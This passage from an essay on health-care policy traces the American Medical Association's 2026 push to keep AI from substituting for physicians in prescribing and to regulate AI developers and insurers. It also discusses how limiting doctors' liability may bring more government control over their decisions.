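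Some doctors see Doctronic as a threat rather than an example to follow. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March cited the company and asked for model legislation declaring that AI will not be used as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also asked for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The resolution's supporters would rather keep the work of renewing prescriptions, even though doctors could be free of liability for renewals they took no part in.

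### Asking the government for rules

The Stanford physicians feared that computers would bring more government control of their practices. In 2026, the AMA, the country's largest physicians' group, is asking legislatures to regulate AI companies' insurance and disclosures and to rewrite part of liability law. In June, it also opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review in coverage decisions, and called for regulation of how insurers use such systems.

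Doctors still object to government control. The AMA fought the federal anti-discrimination rule on decision tools, and its later principles on AI still described the original proposal as a "sweeping liability proposal". In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA accepted that the final rule was much more permissive but complained that it still placed new duties on physicians and exposed them to penalties. The AMA wants the government to control developers and insurers and to leave doctors alone. Its position was similar in 1980, when it called for an end to government-directed review.

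The American Medical Association may not be able to limit doctors' liability without increasing government control over their work. If a law protects only doctors who use a tool as intended, a court or an agency has to decide what proper use is. It might require doctors to read certain warnings, record their reasons or complete a course before they use a program. Each requirement could be sensible, but together they would give the government more say over how doctors make decisions.
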